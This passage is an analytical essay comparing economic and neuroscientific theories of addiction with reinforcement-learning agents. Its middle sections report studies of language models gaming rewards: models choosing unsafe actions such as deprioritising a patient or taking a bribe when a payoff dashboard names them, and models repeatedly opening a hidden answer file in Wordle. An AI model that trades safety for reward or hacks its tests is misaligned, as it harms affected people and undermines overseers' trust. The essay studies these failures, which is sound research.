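*Harmful Addiction* calls drug use compulsive when it differs from what the person would have chosen if they could have committed beforehand. A drug is addictive if using it makes later use more compulsive. In the lunch example, burgers would be addictive in this way if each one raised the v of the next. The woman would be worse off even before she gave in, because as v rises from 4 to just under 5, she keeps choosing the salad but her satisfaction falls from 7 to almost 6.

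Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that drug taxes make people worse off, whereas prohibition may make them better off. Roughly, a taxed drug is still available, so people must either resist it or pay more to give in, while an effective ban removes it. Their model can also produce cycles in which a person periodically enters rehab.

The two theories disagree about an ex-smoker who spends an evening next to an open packet and doesn't smoke. In Bernheim and Rangel's theory, he took a risk but lost nothing, because the cue didn't trigger him. In Gul and Pesendorfer's, the packet made his evening worse even though he resisted it. If he gives in, Bernheim and Rangel would say the cue bypassed his commitment, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer would say he still compared his options and the temptation outweighed his commitment.

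A standard reinforcement-learning agent values a situation by the best action available there, so adding an option it will reject leaves the value unchanged. It would therefore have no reason to avoid temptation merely because resisting is unpleasant. It could have a reason to avoid cues if it had learned that they sometimes made it act badly.

### Rats that chase the signal

Some rats approach a cue that predicts food, and researchers call them sign-trackers. Rats that instead go to where the food will arrive are called goal-trackers. The cue is usually a lever, and the rat gets the food whether or not it touches the lever, so sign-tracking gains it nothing. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* argues that expecting food can't by itself explain sign-tracking, which also depends on the kind of cue and on the animal's bodily state.

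Shelly Flagel and colleagues concluded in 2011 that sign-tracking depends on dopamine and goal-tracking does not. But *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* later found that learning either response required D1 dopamine receptors, while only sign-tracking also required D2 receptors.

Researchers study sign-trackers partly because they may resemble people who are vulnerable to addiction. According to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, sign-trackers may be slower to stop responding when the food no longer comes. A later study disputed the finding that they also keep approaching the lever after the food has lost its value. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* reproduces both kinds of behaviour with two parallel learning systems. An artificial agent with two such systems could therefore learn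 to pursue a signal of reward even when that means getting less of the reward itself.

These experiments show that the same cue can attract one animal and only signal reward to another. They don't show that a cue can overcome a commitment, because the rats had no reason to avoid the lever.

### Craving depends on the situation

The evidence in people is closer to Bernheim and Rangel's theory. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit increase in measures of cues and craving was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. This link is strong, but people who crave a drug more may also differ in other ways that make relapse more likely.

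Robinson and Berridge add that the surroundings in which a person has taken a drug strongly affect whether its cues have any effect. A 2010 study by Reuven Dar and colleagues suggests that the prospect of being able to smoke also affects craving. They asked flight attendants who smoked to rate their craving during short and long flights. Craving at the end of a short flight was about as strong as at the end of a long one, and much stronger than at the same time into a long flight. If craving depended only on the time since the last cigarette, it should have been equal at the same time into both flights and highest at the end of the long one.

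Craving also affects how people value a drug they will receive later. In 2007 Gary Badger and colleagues studied people taking buprenorphine, an opioid medicine, for heroin addiction. The participants valued an extra dose more highly just before their regular dose, when they were craving, than just afterwards. They did so even when they would not receive the extra dose for five days, by which time their present craving would be irrelevant.

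That result is a problem for Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that addicts understand their own weakness. If people judge future cravings by how they feel now, they will take too few precautions when they are calm. Suppose the moderate user in the table believes his risk on an evening out is 10 per cent when it is really 40. He expects the evening to be worth 9 and goes out, but on average it is worth only 6, less than the 7 he would have got by staying at home.

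### A dashboard that names the paying action

Language models can also learn to respond to a cue by doing something they otherwise avoid. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that could see a display of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. They report that the models became "addicted" to the display, which they call reward-channel addiction. *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard* (2026), a podcast episode scripted by an AI model, describes the experiments in detail. It matches Che and Wu's abstract on the main results, but its exact figures may be wrong, since AI-written retellings can contain errors.

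Che and Wu built a set of artificial workplace decisions called MoneyWorld. In each one, the model gets a role, a task and a list of actions. Every action has a payoff in money, which the training rewards, and a true quality, which the researchers measure but don't reward. The actions that pay best do the task badly.

According to the podcast, the action descriptions in Che and Wu's first version already showed which action paid best. They trained one policy with a visible dashboard, one with the dashboard hidden and one with a dashboard showing random information. All three learned to chase money, and the average quality of their choices fell from about 8.5 to 3. The dashboard made no measurable difference, and changing the displayed balance didn't change what the models did.

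In the second version, a model could find out which action paid best only by reading the dashboard. The paying action changed from one episode to the next. It earned about 14, an honest action earned about 4, and guessing among the dishonest actions earned less than 3 on average. We can calculate what the dashboard was worth:

value of the dashboard = best average reward with it − best average reward without it

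This comes to about 14 − 4 = 10 in the second version, but zero in the first, where the model could already identify the rewarded action. Training for reward therefore encouraged models to rely on the dashboard only in the second version.

In work settings it had not seen in training, the policy trained with a visible dashboard chose the rewarded action 97 to 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed which action the dashboard named, the policy's choice changed to match. It chose a dishonest action only about 10 per cent of the time when they hid the dashboard. The policies trained with a hidden or random dashboard stayed honest throughout.

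Those near-perfect rates came from an unusually informative training method, which scored every action on the list each time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores only the action the model chose, the effect was still large, with a rate of about 77 to 83 per cent in new settings.

### Safe until an unsafe action pays

Che and Wu then tested whether the habit would override a model's safety training. They trained models on money tasks in areas such as tutoring and sales, with no safety content, and tested them on decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare. Each decision offered one safe action and several unsafe ones, such as hiding a known risk. Before the money training, the models always chose the safe action. Afterwards, according to the podcast, they chose an unsafe action every time the dashboard showed that it paid, and the safe action every time the dashboard was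 hidden. In one healthcare case, the original model referred the patient's case for review, while the trained model marked it low priority to clear the queue.

Another experiment kept the normal reward for the safe action but offered about three times as much for an unsafe one. The money-trained model learned to take this bribe in all three training runs when the dashboard displayed it, and in none of the three when it was hidden. A model without the money training learned to take the displayed bribe in one run of three, or perhaps two with longer training. Three runs are too few to estimate how much the money training mattered, especially since some models without it took the bribe too.

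The switch from safe to unsafe behaviour appeared in models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. But one Qwen model showed no effect until the researchers made its choices more random during training, so the result depends partly on the settings. Each decision was a single multiple-choice question, which is much simpler than the long tasks AI agents now carry out.

### Addiction, or a conditional rule?

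Che and Wu's results fit the plainer description that the models learned to choose whatever the dashboard indicated would be rewarded. This rule explains why they followed the dashboard when it changed, behaved safely when it was hidden, and became unsafe again when it returned. It also explains why the dashboard had no effect when it was redundant. Surprisingly, the models applied the rule even to safety decisions they had never seen in training.

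*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* supports the simpler description. Its models learned hacks that depended on the context and sometimes found new hacks in other contexts. Their general behaviour changed little, except that they sought success or reward when it was easy to get.

The model in Che and Wu's experiment resembles Bernheim and Rangel's addict in that past experience strengthens the response to a cue, and removing the cue brings back the earlier behaviour. But the dashboard is more than a cue, because it also shows which unsafe action pays. Without that information, an agent that calmly weighed safety against money would also go back to the safe action. The experiment therefore can't show whether the cue bypassed the model's commitment to safety or the money outweighed it.

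Researchers could test whether a model is weighing its options or is in something like Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode by keeping the dashboard visible and varying the payoff. If the dashboard names an unsafe action but shows a payoff of zero, a model that weighs its options should choose the safe action, while a model in the hot mode would still choose the unsafe one. Researchers could also remove the dashboard and state the payoff in an ordinary sentence, to see whether the display affects the model's choice beyond the information it gives.

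Whatever the result of such a test, the training had changed the models, because they now made an exception to a rule they had previously followed. The results don't show that the models sought out the dashboard, preferred to be rid of it or kept following it after doing so stopped earning reward. Without such evidence, "conditional rule" is the better name. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) is more careful with a similar comparison. It uses theories from criminology to study reward hacking, but says that it borrows them as sources of hypotheses, "not as claims that machines are offenders".

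### Does one hack lead to another?

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "addictive", but for a pattern within a single session. The researchers added files to text-based games and hid the solution in one of them. A program recorded a hack whenever a model opened that file, so no person or other model had to judge what had happened.

In a test of repetition, models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in a row and could remember the earlier games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these ten-game sessions. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this setting. The models that did hack often needed several games to discover the file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

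Roth and colleagues find that the rate of hacking is much higher after a first hack than overall. But this would happen even if hacking created no urge to hack again. Suppose a model plays sessions of ten games. In half of the sessions, it finds the file with the answers in the fifth game and opens it in every game from then on, perhaps only because it remembers where the file is. It then hacks in 30 per cent of all games but in 100 per cent of the games that follow a first hack.

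Another possibility is that the model copies its own recent behaviour, since language models tend to continue patterns in their input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) can help separate these explanations. It showed agents a successful cheat, presented either as the agent's own earlier attempt or as a teammate's. Both versions reveal that the cheat works, so if agents copied it more often when it was presented as their own, knowing that it works could not be the whole explanation.

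Roth and colleagues argue that repeated hacks are probably deliberate, and found reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them. But deliberate repetition is weak evidence of addiction. A commuter who discovers a shortcut will probably take it every day because it works. It's also unclear whether the models were giving up a commitment, since the standard Wordle instructions did not forbid opening other files. In a separate experiment with single games, telling models not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, which is better evidence that models sometimes break a rule to win.

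To test for something closer to addiction, researchers could let a model use the file for several games and then fill it with wrong answers. A model that used the file only as a convenient trick should stop once it noticed that the file made it lose. If the model kept opening the file and entering the wrong words, even though it could solve the puzzles honestly, it would be more reasonable to call its behaviour addictive.

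## Can a faulty learning signal change what an agent values?

A model that kept opening a file of wrong answers should eventually stop, because each loss produces a negative prediction error, which lowers the estimated value of opening the file. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs disable this correction. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the user expected the dose. If dopamine carries the prediction error, every dose will register as better than expected, no matter how many the user has taken.

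### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Redish added a term, D, for the dopamine surge that the drug produces chemically. Apart from discounting, his prediction error for a drug is

delta = max(R + V(next) − V(now) + D, D)

R is the drug's ordinary reward, which the agent can learn to predict. The agent uses whichever of the two expressions is larger, so delta never falls below D. Food causes no surge, and the agent uses the ordinary equation for it.

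Suppose R and D are both 1, nothing rewarding follows the drug, and each trial moves the estimate by a tenth of delta.

- On the first trial delta is 1 + 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, and the estimate rises from 0 to 0.2.
- On the second trial delta is 1.8, and the estimate rises to 0.38.
- On the seventh trial the estimate passes 1, the drug's ordinary reward. From then on delta is always 1, so the estimate rises by 0.1 every time.
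- On trial 97 the estimate passes 10, the value of a food that is really five times as rewarding as R and D together.

If the drug were just an ordinary reward of 2, its estimate would settle at 2. The estimate instead climbs endlessly because Redish kept delta from falling below D, however small D is. In his own simulations, D was only 0.025 and R was 1, so the ordinary reward explained early use and the surge gradually became the main cause.

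Redish's agent can still choose other options over the drug, because it chooses between options in proportion to their estimated values. This may explain why people use less cocaine when they can earn vouchers for abstaining. The model predicts that vouchers work best early, before the drug's estimated value has grown. It also predicts that users become less sensitive to price with experience, whereas Redish interprets Becker and Murphy's theory as predicting that demand for drugs responds to price much as demand for other goods does.

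The agent values a promise at 5 throughout, but its estimate of the drug's value rises above 5 on trial 47. From then on, the false value it has learned for the drug outweighs the promise.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values really grow forever. He suggested that the brain might respond less to dopamine after each dose, and simulated this by multiplying R and D by 0.99 each time. In the example above, the drug's estimated value would then level off at about 10.3.

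The model explains relapse less well. An estimate of 10 takes 97 trials to build up but falls below 1 after 22 trials without the drug. Redish acknowledged that such simple decay is a poor model of extinction, the fading of a learned response when its reward stops, because extinguished responses can return.

### Do drugs defeat blocking?

Redish's sharpest prediction is that drugs should prevent an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts a food pellet worth 1. The experimenters then turn on a light with the tone and deliver the same pellet. The tone already predicts the pellet fully, so delta is 0 and the rat learns little or nothing about the light. With a drug, delta is never less than D, so the light should gain value too. A drug user would therefore keep learning new cues for the drug long after the old ones predicted it perfectly.

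Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found blocking, which contradicts the prediction. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (2014), Jaffe, Pham and colleagues argue that cocaine may be a poor test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but reduces the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the short bursts of activity thought to carry the prediction error. They may be right, but Redish built his model on assumptions about cocaine.

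Jaffe and colleagues then ran the test on 134 rats, using either food or nicotine. The rats trained for ten days with one cue and four more days with a second cue. For some rats, the first cue already predicted the reward, so it should have blocked learning about the second. To measure what the rats had learned, the researchers let them press one lever that switched on a cue and another that did nothing. A rat that didn't care about the cue would press each lever half the time.

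| Reward | Presses for the second cue, no blocking expected | Presses for the second cue, blocking expected |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 69% | 59% |
| Nicotine | 55% | 57% |

Blocking occurred with food but not with nicotine. However, neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue significantly more than half the time, so there may have been no learning to block. The food and nicotine results also did not differ significantly (p = 0.08).

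The case for Redish's prediction therefore depends on the seven nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue. They chose the lever for the first cue 91 per cent of the time and the lever for the second 74 per cent. Jaffe and colleagues interpret this as a lack of blocking because the difference was not statistically significant, but with seven rats even a large difference could fail to reach significance, so I don't think this result is enough to support the prediction.

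Another prediction of Redish's model has better support. An experienced user should have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug, whereas a fully predicted food produces a burst only at the cue. *Disordered gambling* notes that recordings in animals taking cocaine show both bursts, but that tests in humans are less clear. The drug's direct effect on dopamine is therefore well supported, at least in animals, but the claim that this effect overrides learning about every new cue is not.

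*Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) places the idea in a broader framework, in which addiction can arise from several faults in how people make decisions.

### Is addiction a habit?

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, neuroscientists at Cambridge, developed an influential theory in which people first take a drug because they want its effects, then from habit, and eventually from compulsion. Habit here means that a situation triggers an action without the person thinking about the result.

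Researchers test for habits by devaluing the outcome. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever is worth 5, because it brings a food pellet. Experimenters then let the rat eat pellets away from the lever and make it ill, so that a pellet is now worth −3. When the rat returns to the lever, it should press less if it thinks ahead to the pellet, but as much as before if it relies on the stored value of 5. The experimenters give no pellets during this test, because tasting one would let even a habitual rat learn that pressing is no longer worth it.

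Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, distinguishes a habit, which weakens after the animal experiences the worse outcome, from a compulsion, which does not. Redish's drug estimate would count as compulsive by this definition, because even if the drug came with an illness worth −5, delta would still be D and the estimate would keep rising.

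Most animal studies suggest that drug seeking is habitual. For example, *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports that repeated doses of cocaine made rats' behavior habitual. But Hogarth points out that habits often don't appear when animals face more complex choices or when their responses are still rewarded, and human drug use usually meets both conditions. He also describes rats that pressed one lever to get access to a second, which delivered cocaine. When experimenters disconnected the second lever, the rats immediately pressed the first one less, even though the second lever was absent during the test. They must have been acting on what they expected the first lever to lead to.

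The results in people are mixed. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a devaluation test on 72 people addicted to cocaine and 53 controls. After long training, the cocaine users kept responding for rewards that had lost their value, but the training did not have the same effect on how they avoided electric shocks. According to Hogarth, most human studies have not found drug users to be more prone to habit. He suggests that in the studies that did, participants may have paid too little attention to learn which action led to which result.

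Hogarth cites other experiments in which people chose a drug less often as soon as they had taken their fill of it or read a health warning. In one, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted chose tobacco less often if the researchers had put them in a good mood, and more often if they had put them in a bad mood. He concludes that people with addictions mostly take drugs deliberately, because distress raises the value they expect from the drug until it outweighs their wish to abstain.

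Robinson and Berridge also object that addicts have to plan. An addict may need to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a price, and these problems are different every day. This shows that habit can't explain all of addiction, but it could still explain the last step, taking the drug. A smoker may plan a trip to buy cigarettes and then light one without thinking.

Robinson and Berridge repeat a good example of such a lapse. A man was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that the man was smoking as he spoke. He had always lit a cigarette after eating, and out of habit he had done so again without noticing, despite his resolution not to smoke.

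They add that reasons other than habit, such as "wanting", can keep an animal working for a devalued reward. Evidence from the brain is ambiguous in the same way. *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* found that, in rats that had responded little beforehand, nicotine increased the dopamine that cues released in the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits. But Robinson and Berridge point out that this region also contributes to "wanting".

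*Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) combines an account of habits with Redish's idea of a distorted learning signal. In their model, the brain makes decisions at several levels, from abstract plans down to simple movements, and drugs distort learning most at the lower levels. A person might then correctly value staying sober at 8 and having a drink tonight at 2, but overvalue the turn toward the bar. Keramati and Gutkin use this difference between levels to explain why addicts take a drug while calling it a mistake.

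Researchers still disagree about how much habits matter in addiction. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, defends the theory that habits can become compulsive. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, accept that drug use can become habitual but reject a sharp division between habits and goal-directed choices. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of alcohol studies in animals, which found gradual transitions between the two. They point out that people with alcohol problems can unlearn an automatic tendency to approach alcohol, though it takes intensive training.

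### Mice that accept a shock for dopamine

A drug has many effects besides raising dopamine, so Redish's D is hard to study in isolation. Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues avoided this problem by letting mice press a lever that activated their dopamine neurons with light. In work published in 2018, only some of the mice kept stimulating themselves once they had to endure electric shocks to do so.

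Those mice had developed lastingly stronger connections to the dorsal striatum from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging what things are worth. When the researchers strengthened the same connections in mice that had given up, the mice began pressing despite the shock. Weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

These experiments are strong evidence that stimulating dopamine neurons can lead mice to keep pressing despite punishment, without any drug. But Redish's equation alone doesn't explain why some mice stopped. If every mouse had the same D and learning rate, then after enough presses all of them should have valued pressing enough to continue despite the shock. Either the mice differed in how strongly the stimulation affected their learning, or persistence required a further change in the brain.

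It is also unclear whether the persistent mice had become insensitive to punishment. Hogarth argues that animals that accept punishment for a drug simply value the drug more, because they also work harder for it. As with Olds's rats, a stronger shock could help settle this. Even then, the comparison with human addiction would be limited. Heinz and colleagues note that animals in such experiments are punished immediately, whereas much of the harm from human addiction comes long afterwards.

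### How learning can go wrong without a drug

People become addicted to gambling, which involves no drug. *Disordered gambling* raises this as an objection to Redish's model, which seems to imply that only drugs can produce addiction. But learning can also go wrong without an artificial surge of dopamine.

An agent may learn less from losses than from wins. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* found this pattern in animals given cocaine or amphetamine. Suppose a bet wins or loses 1 with equal chance, and an agent learns at a rate of 0.1 when the result is better than it expected but only 0.05 when it is worse. Its estimate of the bet's value will settle, on average, at about 0.33, although the true value is 0. It would also overvalue bad bets, expecting a profit whenever the chance of winning is more than one in three. The drugs caused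 the imbalance in these animals, but an agent could have the same imbalance for other reasons.

Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, describe a subtler fault. They imagine a person who goes through the same ten steps every evening, such as leaving the office, catching a train and ordering a beer, which brings a reward of 1. After years of this, the person may represent each step only by how close it is to the beer. The value of a step is then

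V = w × 0.97^(steps left)

where w is a single number that learning can adjust. While the person goes straight to the pub every evening, w stays at 1 and nothing is surprising.

Now the person starts to resist, holding back three times out of four at each step. Each delay brings the beer no closer, so it produces a small negative error and lowers w. But all ten steps share w, so the delays also lower the estimate for the beer itself. When the person gives in, the beer is better than expected. With Shimomura and colleagues' main settings, this positive error comes to about 0.4 on a typical lapse and doesn't fade with practice. An agent with a separate estimate for each step would avoid the problem, because the delays would lower only its estimates for the earlier steps.

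In their model, a punishment introduced after the beer also has little effect. Their simulations show that an ordinary reward could produce a lasting error like the one Redish attributed to drugs, but not that this happens in people.

### A snake with a drug problem

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir tried to extend Redish's model to artificial agents in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). They trained Q-learning programs to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or its own tail. An ordinary seed earned 20 points and lengthened the snake by one square. A "drug" seed earned more points but lengthened the snake by more, which made the rest of the game harder.

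| Food | Points | Squares added | Points per square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seed | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Weak drug | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Strong drug | 120 | 8 | 15 |

Agents trained with either drug scored lower than agents whose drug seeds had no effect. They ate slightly more drug seeds than ordinary seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents had become stuck in a mediocre strategy, and that more exploration could solve this.

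The experiment doesn't test Redish's model, because the drug was only a large immediate reward with a later drawback, and nothing stopped the agents from learning its true value. Scores could also have been lower partly because the game was harder, since even an accidental collision with a drug made the snake longer.

Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour, and chose the strong drug to meet it. On their board of 64 squares, with a snake that starts four squares long, the condition is

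(k − 1) / gamma > 60

where k is the drug's reward divided by a seed's. For the strong drug k is 6 and gamma is 0.9, so the left side is only 5.6. The drug would have had to earn more than 55 times as much as a seed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so addictive behaviour could still have occurred, but the experiment didn't confirm the theory behind it.

### When the reward measures the wrong thing

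An agent can also learn perfectly from a reward that is a poor measure of what its designers wanted. In 2023 Yohan John and colleagues argued that this is one case of a general process they called proxy failure. They argue that whenever a system selects or rewards something according to an imperfect measure of its goal, this creates pressure that tends to make the measure worse.

In one of their examples, officials in colonial Hanoi paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and some people responded by breeding rats. Another is dopamine, which helps direct behaviour toward things that are good for the body, but which a drug can raise without doing the body any good. A third is the peacock's tail. Peahens may choose mates by their tails because a fine tail is a sign of health, which favours ever larger tails that are a burden to carry.

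This argument is open to criticism because it is so broad. Natural selection doesn't have goals the way an official does, so it is unclear what a peacock's tail fails to achieve. The examples also differ in how they fail. The rat breeders exploited a measure that officials were counting correctly, whereas Redish's drug corrupts the learning signal itself, so a remedy for one might not help with the other. John and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is often only partial, but we can't predict from a general pressure toward failure when the damage will be severe.

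*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more exact answer for one kind of mistake, rewarding a means as if it were an end. Suppose a research group does ordinary work for about 100 days, spends a day on a grant application with a reward of −1, then makes a discovery with a reward of 200 and starts again. Its total reward is 199 every 102 days, or about 2 a day. If someone then rewards the group with 10 for each day spent on applications, because applications lead to discoveries, it can get 10 a day by writing applications forever and making no discoveries. Under the original rewards, it would get −1 a day, the worst possible result.

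Marklund and colleagues prove that in a simple environment like this one, even a slight tendency to reward the means as well as the end leads to the worst result, provided the final reward is large enough and can be reached only rarely. They expect similar failures in more complex environments, but their proof doesn't cover those. They also show how a program that learns a reward from human choices could come to reward the means. A woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but care about her health. A common method of reward learning assumes that she chose what she found immediately rewarding, and so treats vegetables as good in themselves.

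### When a correctly computed reward still leads to failure

Suppose that rewards are bounded and the training process computes them exactly as designed. If an agent can earn at most 1 per step and gamma is 0.9, no action can be worth more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so a correct estimate can't grow forever like Redish's. But the agent may still learn to break a commitment. Let g be the extra reward it gets for doing so, c the reward it loses as a penalty, and w the harm that the commitment was meant to prevent, all on the same scale. An agent that learns perfectly will break the commitment when that does more harm than good if

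c < g < w

For example, an agent that skips a safety check might gain 3 points for speed and lose 1 point as a penalty, even though the expected harm is equivalent to 10 points. The agent will learn to skip the check. A larger penalty may not help if it comes so late that the agent heavily discounts it.

As in Byrnes's account of the first dose, the agent must also discover that skipping is rewarded, either by trying it or by generalising from something similar.

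When c is greater than g, an agent that learns perfectly keeps the commitment, but one that learns badly will break it if it overestimates the advantage of doing so by more than c − g. Such an error could come from unequal learning from wins and losses, a shared estimate like that of Shimomura's drinker, or training that stops too early.

If the agent learns correctly, designers can fix the problem by raising c above g and letting the agent experience the penalty. This wouldn't work on Redish's agent if the penalty came together with the drug, because delta would still be at least D.

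Ordinary training has no equivalent of D, but a programming error could create one. With Africa and Ting's running average, an answer that always earns the same reward eventually stops being reinforced. Suppose a bug made flattering answers score at least 0.2 above the average, however bad they were. Training would then make flattery more likely every time it occurred. In Redish's model, a promise keeps its value while the drug's value rises. The bug would change a commitment to honesty more directly, because the probabilities of a language model's possible answers add up to 1. As flattering answers become more likely, the others together become less likely.

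## Does the drug overpower other rewards, or are the other rewards missing?

In Redish's model, an agent breaks a promise for a drug because the drug's estimated value rises above that of everything else. But an agent can also choose a drug without any such rise in value if it has few alternatives. In many animal experiments, the only lever in a rat's cage delivered a drug. If the rat kept pressing it, the drug might have been overpowering, or the rat might have had nothing better to do. Since about 2010, many researchers have tried to find out which by adding a second lever.

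### Sweet water against cocaine

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave 43 rats a choice between two levers, one that delivered intravenous cocaine and one that gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats first tried each lever twice, then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They preferred the saccharin lever from the second day, and by the end 94 per cent of them preferred it.

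Lenoir and colleagues then tried to tip the choice toward cocaine.

- They raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. The rats still preferred saccharin.
- They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, although cocaine took effect in about six. The preference weakened slightly but did not reverse.
- They let 11 rats take cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks, during which the rats' daily intake rose from about 7 mg to 26 mg. None of these rats preferred cocaine afterwards.

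The same laboratory later pooled five years of such experiments in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*. Only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine, and the share stayed below 15 per cent even among those that had taken the most.

The procedure probably exaggerates these results. A rat with eight choices a day has to give up one reward to get the other. Kearns (2025), in *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice*, compares this to having a low income and describes an experiment in which baboons chose between heroin and food. When they could choose every two minutes, they took about 80 portions of each per day. When they had to wait 12 minutes between choices, they cut back sharply on heroin but only a little on food. An animal that gives up a drug when choices are scarce may therefore still take plenty of it when it can choose often.

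The rats may also have chosen saccharin partly out of habit. Kearns describes experiments by Youna Vandaele and colleagues in which rats' choices no longer reflected what they valued at that moment. Some rats kept choosing saccharin over cocaine even after they had drunk their fill of saccharin, or after the experimenters had paired it with illness. Other rats chose water and then often didn't drink it.

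Some animals do choose the drug over food. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes monkeys that chose cocaine over their only source of food almost every time for eight days and lost 6 to 10 per cent of their body weight. Olds's hungry rats also neglected food for brain stimulation. So a reward can overpower even the need for food, but cocaine does not overpower every alternative, or do so in every species.

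### Companions and Rat Park

Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues gave rats a choice between two levers, one that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. The rats opened the door more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine, according to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), an account from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse.

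Choosing the companion also affected later craving, which the researchers measured by how often rats pressed for methamphetamine in a 30-minute test. Among rats that had simply lost access to the drug, presses rose from about 25 on the first day to 38 on day 15 in females, and from about 15 to 35 in males. Among rats that had given up the drug for a companion, males and females pressed about 20 times on both days. By day 45 they pressed slightly more, but the increase was not significant.

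*Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports that companionship prevented drug taking regardless of how a rat scored for signs of addiction modelled on the psychiatric criteria. The effect was weaker when the companion came after a delay or with a punishment. The result may not extend to every drug, since *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports that rats preferred alcohol to companionship.

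The Rat Park experiments are much more famous but provide weaker evidence. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and colleagues at Simon Fraser University compared rats kept alone in small cages with rats living together in an 8.8-square-metre enclosure with sawdust, boxes and a climbing pole. According to the popular story, the isolated rats became addicted to morphine and the rats living together refused it.

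Gage and Sumnall's *Rat Park* gives a more complicated account. The first experiment began with 22 rats in the park and ten in isolation. By the end only two isolated females were left, and they drank the most morphine. When morphine solution was the only drink, the park rats consumed an average of 18.6 mg of morphine and the isolated rats 13.3 mg. But on days when all the rats could choose water instead, the isolated rats drank more morphine than the park rats. In a second experiment, with 36 rats, housing made a difference only when the solution was very sweet, and the difference was largest when the solution contained the least morphine.

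The researchers also measured the isolated rats' drinking by weighing their bottles, which could leak, but counted drops in the park. In 1996 Bruce Petrie repeated the second experiment with methods meant to remove this bias. His colony rats drank about as much morphine as Alexander's had, but his isolated rats drank much less, perhaps because the strain of rat had changed. Alexander recalls that a graduate student in his laboratory also failed to get a significant result. Other experiments on housing have also had conflicting results. In one, rats raised in a richer environment drank more cocaine than those raised in a poorer one, and in another, isolated rats learned to press a lever for cocaine more readily than sociable ones.

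Vandaele says in *From concepts to treatment* that numerous studies have since replicated Rat Park's findings. But those studies mostly support a different claim, that rats take less of a drug when they can get another reward instead. Rat Park compared rats living in different housing, whereas Lenoir's and Venniro's experiments varied what a rat gave up each time it took the drug.

### Demand curves

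Economists use a demand curve to describe how much a consumer wants something. The curve shows how much they consume at each price. For a rat, the price is the number of lever presses per portion. Elasticity is the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. While elasticity is below 1, demand is inelastic, and the rat presses more in total as the price rises. Once it exceeds 1, demand is elastic, and the rat presses less.

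Steven Hursh and Alan Silberberg proposed a formula in 2008 that researchers often fit to such curves:

log Q = log Q₀ + k × (e^(−α × Q₀ × C) − 1)

Q is consumption, C is the price in presses per portion, Q₀ is consumption when C is close to zero, and k sets the range over which consumption can vary. The important number is α. The larger it is, the faster consumption falls as C rises. With Q₀ = 10, k = 2, α = 0.005 and logarithms to base 10, a rat takes about 8 portions when each requires 1 press, 1.6 when each requires 10, and 0.5 when each requires 20. Its total presses rise from 8 to 16, then fall to 11.

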